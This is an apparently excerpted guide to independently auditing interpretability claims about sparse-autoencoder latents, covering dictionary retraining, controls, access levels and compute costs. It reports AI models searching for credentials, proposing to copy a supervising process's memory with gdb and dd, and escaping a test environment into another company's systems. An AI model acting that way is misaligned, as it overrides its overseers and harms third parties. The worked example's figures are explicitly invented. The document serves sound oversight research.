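Before looking for the disputed latent, the reviewer needs a precise claim from the developer, several new dictionaries, and evidence that those dictionaries recover features they should recover. A well-funded reviewer can afford the computing power, even for a large model, but access to the model is much harder to get.

### Before any training

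A statement like "a deception feature was active" is too vague to test. The developer should supply:

- the snapshot and the layer
- the latent's encoder and decoder vectors, its bias or threshold, and the type and width of the dictionary
- a description of the text used for training, preferably with a sample
- passages on which the latent should fire, and similar passages on which it shouldn't
- the claimed effect, with the steering strengths, the layers and token positions involved, and the rule for scoring the model's behaviour
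- the number of latents that staff looked at before choosing this one.

In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic gives steering strength as a fraction of the average length of the activation vectors at the layer, and adds the steering vector at every token. A reviewer who steered only the last token, or who read a strength of 0.1 as an absolute length, would run a different experiment.

The reviewer then fixes the matching rule and writes it down. For most claims, a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 and an activation correlation of at least 0.5 on fresh text would be reasonable. When Lim and colleagues added the same correlation requirement to their decoder rule, they could predict stability almost exactly as well as before. For a claim about behaviour, the reviewer must also compare the features' effects.

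It would also help if the reviewer didn't know which latent is in dispute. The developer could hand over 111 unlabelled vectors in random order: the disputed one, 50 stable controls and 60 comparable controls. A third party would keep the key until the reviewer had recorded the matches for all 111. Otherwise the reviewer might be tempted to search a little harder for the disputed latent than for the others.

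### Training and controls

Six dictionaries seem a sensible minimum, three at the developer's width and three that are several times wider. If the latent has a 30% chance of reappearing in any one dictionary, the chance of at least one match is 66% with three dictionaries and 88% with six. Each run needs new starting weights and should use the training text in a different order. That text should include transcripts like those in the claim.

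A reviewer could copy two standard precautions that Lim and colleagues took against dead latents, which are latents that have stopped firing. They started each encoder vector as a copy of its decoder vector, and they added a training term that revives dead latents. In one of their dictionaries with k = 64, 97% of latents then fired at least 100 times in 1.31 million tokens.

Training on less text is a bad way to save money. When Ghosh and colleagues trained BatchTopK dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B on only 5 million tokens, the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as those of a dictionary trained on 500 million. But only 2% of the latents had a strict match in the 500-million-token dictionary, compared with 29% after training on 50 million tokens.

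The stable controls are latents that reappeared each time the developer retrained its own dictionary. If the developer hasn't retrained it, a reviewer with access to the whole dictionary can use Lim and colleagues' classifier to pick likely candidates. A reviewer who can't recover about 90% of the stable controls should fix the training before drawing conclusions about the disputed latent.

The comparable controls fire about as often as the disputed latent and respond to similar things. Their match rate estimates how likely the disputed latent was to reappear, and the odds calculation in the section on failed matches uses this estimate. Sixty controls and six dictionaries give 360 comparisons, but these aren't independent, because one badly trained dictionary will miss many controls at once. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation* likewise treats comparisons between seeds as dependent. The reviewer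 should therefore report the match rate for each dictionary separately.

The reviewer gets a null baseline by repeating the whole search on randomly rotated copies of the dictionaries. With access to the model's full weights, they can also repeat the training on a randomised copy of the model.

### From single latents to effects

The reviewer looks for a single matching latent in each dictionary before trying groups, because a large enough group can match any direction. In a space of d dimensions, d latents with linearly independent decoder vectors can do this exactly if their weights can be negative. Limiting the group to eight latents with positive weights makes a false match much less likely. The reviewer can also choose the group on half of the text and score it on the other half.

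Suppose d is 16,384 and a dictionary has about a million latents. If the latents' directions were random, the best single one would have a cosine of about 0.04 with the developer's vector, and the best eight together would reach about 0.12. A group that reaches 0.9 is therefore very unlikely to have done so by chance. A match between larger subspaces is only a reason to keep looking for such a group.

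The reviewer next examines activations on fresh text, then tests passages that distinguish between rival labels, and finally runs steering and ablation experiments. The table lists what the results would mean for each of the five assertions a developer might make.

| Assertion | Supports it | Counts against it | Leaves it open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existence | Matches well above the null in several dictionaries | Nearly all comparable controls reappear, but neither the latent nor a small group does | The comparable controls are mostly missing too |
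| Firing | The developer's latent and its matches fire on fresh passages that fit the description and rarely on others | The latent often fires elsewhere or misses many fitting passages | The reviewer has too few fitting passages |
| Label | The latent follows the label where rival labels predict something else | The latent follows a rival label | The rival labels predict the same activations |
| Effect | Steering and ablation change the behaviour more than control vectors do, with both the developer's latent and its match | Both latents have effects close to zero, with narrow error margins, over many episodes | Steering works but ablation doesn't, or the two latents have different effects |
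| Absence | Probes and dictionaries that detect equally rare concepts find nothing | A latent or probe that passes the label tests detects the concept | The dictionaries also lack latents for equally rare concepts |

A claim can do well on one row and badly on another, so the reviewer should report a result for each assertion the developer made instead of a single verdict on "the feature".

### What each level of access permits

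| Access | What the reviewer can do | What they have to take on trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published examples | Judge whether the examples fit the label | The choice of examples, and everything about the latent and the model |
| Decoder vector | Compare it with any dictionary that already exists for the same model | The vector's origin, and when the latent fires |
| Stored activations with their text | Train dictionaries and probes, match latents, compare firing on that text | That the activations come from the stated snapshot and layer, and that nobody filtered the text |
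| Running and steering the model | Test new passages, steer, ablate, collect activations on any text | That the interface serves the stated snapshot and returns its real activations |
| Full weights | All of the above, on any layer, plus tests on a randomised copy | That these are the weights behind the claim, and the developer's account of its training data |

Published examples are weak evidence partly because labels are easy to believe. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, asked a language model to write audit reports on 60 passages of AI policy. The model also received evidence about how Gemma 2 2B represented each passage, including labels for sparse-autoencoder latents. The report-writing model cited 93% of the autoencoder entries it received, and 96% when Yoo secretly swapped in the evidence from a different passage. Of the 60 reports written with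 the wrong evidence, 39 were largely correct about the policy but badly misused the evidence about Gemma, and only three of those 39 warned that this evidence was weak.

The auditor was a small model (Qwen 2.5 7B), and it could get the policy right from the passage alone. But a reviewer who uses AI to read feature reports should still include some mismatched examples and check whether the AI flags them.

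To find out when the latent fires, the reviewer needs activations and at least part of the encoder. For a ReLU or JumpReLU dictionary, the reviewer needs only the latent's own encoder vector, its bias or threshold, and any shared bias that the encoder subtracts. For TopK, the reviewer needs every encoder vector, because whether one latent fires depends on the scores of the others.

Whether the reviewer uses stored activations or remote access, the developer could substitute something else for the model's real response. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers. The simulated developer sometimes answered a query with the classifier's response to a different input, and a detector was trained to tell these answers from genuine ones. Detection depended mainly on access to hidden layers, and the early layers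 helped most. The experiment didn't involve language models, and a developer that controls the interface could in principle fake the hidden layers too.

As a practical safeguard, the reviewer could choose the text and then watch the developer rerun a random 1% of it. The developer could also publish a cryptographic hash of the snapshot (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file) when it makes the claim. An inspector could later check that the weights on the server give the same hash.

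Access to the full weights is the best option technically, but developers have the most reason to refuse it. The reviewer could get nearly the same evidence by sending their own training code to run on the developer's computers and receiving only the match scores and test results.

### What outside reviewers have done

At the start of 2026, most outside assessments still relied on public information and public products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). When reviewers did see private information, developers could substantially influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication.

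METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, is one of the reviewers with the most access. The private evidence for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) consisted of existing internal documents (including unredacted samples from Anthropic's alignment tests), written answers and interviews with staff. Anthropic also completed a checklist of assumptions that METR expected its conclusions to depend on. A later review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used answers to more than two dozen questions. Such evidence is good for finding gaps in a developer's reasoning, but it doesn't test whether a latent would reappear in a second dictionary.

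Such a test might help with one of METR's disagreements with Anthropic. In its review of the risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) worried that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the results of the alignment assessment, and recommended a deeper investigation. The dispute is about the model's internal state, so interviews with staff can't do much to resolve it.

METR's access has since widened. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes (2026) reported that the team had six members, with company equipment and internal tools, and that Anthropic could still require some sensitive findings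 to be redacted.

Redactions can remove much of the evidence from a published review. When METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it was free to include its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material. A reviewer of a feature claim would want at least that right, and ideally an advance agreement to publish the cosines, match rates and control results.

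An investigation at OpenAI had much tighter limits. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers worked from seven questions agreed beforehand and couldn't query the main model involved. A reviewer working under those terms couldn't have run even the steering tests.

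It is unclear whether any outside reviewer has retrained a dictionary on a frontier model. Employee-like access could make this possible if it includes activations and enough computing power.

### What it would cost

Multiplying d activations by an encoder with F latents takes about 2dF operations, one multiplication and one addition for each weight. The decoder takes the same number, and calculating how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many as the encoder and decoder combined. Training therefore takes about 12dF operations per token. TopK can take fewer, because the decoder has to process only the k active latents.

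Take an open model with 8 billion parameters, d = 4,096, a dictionary with 131,072 latents, and 8 billion tokens of text. One dictionary needs

12 × 4,096 × 131,072 × 8 × 10⁹ ≈ 5 × 10¹⁹ operations

Running the model to produce the activations takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 1.3 × 10²⁰ in total. That is more than twice the compute needed to train one dictionary on them. The reviewer can avoid about a third of the operations by stopping the model at a layer two thirds of the way through.

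Storing the activations at two bytes per number would take about 66 terabytes. Ghosh and colleagues avoided storing them by passing text through the model, holding the activations briefly in a buffer, and discarding them after one use. A reviewer can train all six dictionaries from one such stream, shuffling the buffer differently for each, so the model processes the text only once. The disadvantage is that if a run fails, its activations are no longer available.

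The estimates below give the cost of six dictionaries for the 8-billion-parameter model and for a hypothetical frontier model. They assume that a GPU, the type of chip on which developers train AI, sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and rents for $3 an hour. The frontier model uses 200 billion parameters per token and has d = 16,384. Both figures are guesses, since developers often don't publish them.

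| | 8-billion-parameter model | Hypothetical frontier model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Widths | Six at 131,072 | Three at 131,072, three at 1,048,576 |
| Running the model once | 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations | 3.2 × 10²¹ operations |
| Training all six dictionaries | 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations | 5.6 × 10²¹ operations |
| GPU time | about 300 hours | about 6,100 hours |
| Rental | about $900 | about $18,000 |
| Storage, if needed | 66 terabytes | 262 terabytes |

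The frontier case would take about four days on 64 GPUs. The total cost would be several times the cost of that run, because the reviewer would also have to try different settings, repeat failed runs and pay engineers. That would still probably be small compared with the cost of negotiating access and preparing suitable transcripts.

The test could take much more compute if the feature is rare. The earlier example of a behaviour that occurs once in 5 million tokens needed about 5 million live latents. Training one dictionary of that width would take about 7.9 × 10²¹ operations, more than all six in the table. It would have about 164 billion weights, nearly as many as the model uses per token, so training it would be a serious engineering project. Adding more examples of the behaviour to the text would take less compute.

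Steering needs far fewer operations. Suppose the reviewer tests three vectors at nine strengths on 20 episodes, generating 100 continuations of 5,000 tokens for each combination. That is 270 million tokens, about 3% of the number the model processes to train the dictionaries. Generating text uses GPUs less efficiently than processing existing text, but steering should still be a minor part of the budget.

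### When a new dictionary is unnecessary

If the claim is about when a latent fires or what its label should be, running the developer's own latent on new text tests it more directly and takes less compute than training a second dictionary. Steering with the developer's vector likewise tests the claimed effect without matching latents between dictionaries.

The reviewer should check where the latent fires using its actual value, not the size of the activations along its decoder vector. Directions can overlap, so the second measure can give a latent a spurious score, as it does for "French" on the word "password" in the toy dictionary.

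A linear probe is usually the better choice for checking claims that a concept was absent. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural probes to detect lies by four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The probes had at most about 30,000 weights and were trained on 100 to 3,000 queries per model. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output was crucial, while more queries and larger probes gave modest improvements. On types of lie not in the training examples, larger probes still helped, but access to deeper layers didn't always.

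In a safety review, a probe that fails to detect deception may have learned from the wrong kind of deception, so the reviewer needs examples of several kinds and should hold one kind back for testing. The reviewer also needs to score the probe on new examples, because with 16,384 activations per example and 3,000 examples, a linear probe can almost always separate the training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random.

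A probe starts with a concept the reviewer has chosen, so it can't show that an independent search of the model's activations would find the same latent. It also can't find a concept that nobody thought to label. The new dictionaries are worth training for these purposes.

As an intermediate option, the reviewer could ask the developer to retrain its own dictionary with five new seeds and publish how often the disputed latent reappears. This requires no outside access, since the developer already has the text and code. The reviewer would have to trust the developer to report every run. But if the developer declined, it would be asking readers to accept a latent found in a single run.

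### The "unsafe and risky code" claim, with invented results

This example assumes that Anthropic lets a reviewer run and steer the snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview behind the claim. Anthropic reports that the feature fired intermittently throughout the model's search for credentials and peaked when the model suggested using two low-level tools, gdb and dd, to copy the memory of the process supervising it. Both subtracting and adding the feature's vector reduced the search, but adding it often led to refusals.

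The claim therefore has four parts: that the latent exists, that it fires in this pattern, that "unsafe and risky code" describes it correctly, and that its direction affects the search. The reviewer trains the six dictionaries from the frontier example. Every result in the following table is invented.

| Test | Invented result |
| --- | --- |
| Stable controls | 46 of 50 match in at least five dictionaries |
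| Comparable controls | 62% match in the narrow dictionaries, 48% in the wide ones |
| Best decoder cosine, narrow dictionaries | 0.84, 0.78, 0.55 |
| Best decoder cosine, wide dictionaries | 0.66, 0.67, 0.63 |
| Best cosine with rotated dictionaries | 0.05 |
| Small groups, wide dictionaries | Three latents reach 0.95 together in one, with similar results in the others |
| Activation correlation of the two matches | 0.81 and 0.74 |
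| Ordinary coding sessions that reach the episode's peak value | 4% |

Only two of the six dictionaries contain a single match, but the direction is clearly reproducible. In one of the wide dictionaries, separate latents respond to reading another program's memory, switching off safety checks, and destructive commands. Their cosines are 0.66, 0.65 and 0.64 with Anthropic's vector and about 0.2 with one another. The formula for parent and child latents predicts a cosine of 0.68 for an exactly equal split, so this looks like ordinary feature splitting. The third narrow dictionary has no match, which isn't surprising when 38% of the comparable controls are also missing.

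Both matching latents also peak where the model suggests gdb and dd, so the reviewer confirms the firing pattern. The 4% figure limits what the reviewer can conclude from that pattern. Suppose one session in 1,000 involves a hunt for credentials and 80% of those sessions reach the same peak. Only about 2% of all sessions that reach the peak would then involve such a hunt.

The label does less well when the reviewer tests it on passages that separate risky code from low-level tools. These results are also invented. Anthropic's latent fires on 71% of passages with risky code that uses no low-level tools, such as a web form that passes whatever a visitor types straight to a database. But it also fires on 64% of passages in which a programmer uses gdb harmlessly to debug their own program. It fires on 9% of written security warnings and 2% of ordinary code. "Unsafe and risky code" is therefore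 only part of what the latent represents. The latent's peak in the episode might reflect the tools more than the danger, which weakens the case that the model recognised its actions as unsafe.

To test the effect, the reviewer collects 20 episodes in which the model lacks a credential it needs. The table shows invented results for Anthropic's vector, for the reviewer's closest match to it, and for control vectors from latents on unrelated subjects.

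| Intervention | Search continues: Anthropic's vector | Search continues: reviewer's match | Search continues: controls | Refusals: Anthropic's vector | Refusals: reviewer's match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62% | 62% | 62% | 3% | 3% |
| Subtract at 0.05 | 21% | 27% | 60% | 2% | 3% |
| Add at 0.10 | 18% | 30% | 58% | 55% | 38% |

The two vectors have similar effects, though the reviewer's vector produces a weaker response, as we would expect from a cosine of 0.84. Steering with the controls changes little. These results would confirm that the direction can reduce the search in both of the ways Anthropic described.

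Ablation gives a less definite answer. When the reviewer removes only the amount of the feature that the model produced, the search continues in 57% of cases instead of 62%. The 95% interval for the change runs from a drop of 13 percentage points to a rise of 3. The feature may have contributed a little to the search or nothing, and the reviewer would need more episodes to find out.
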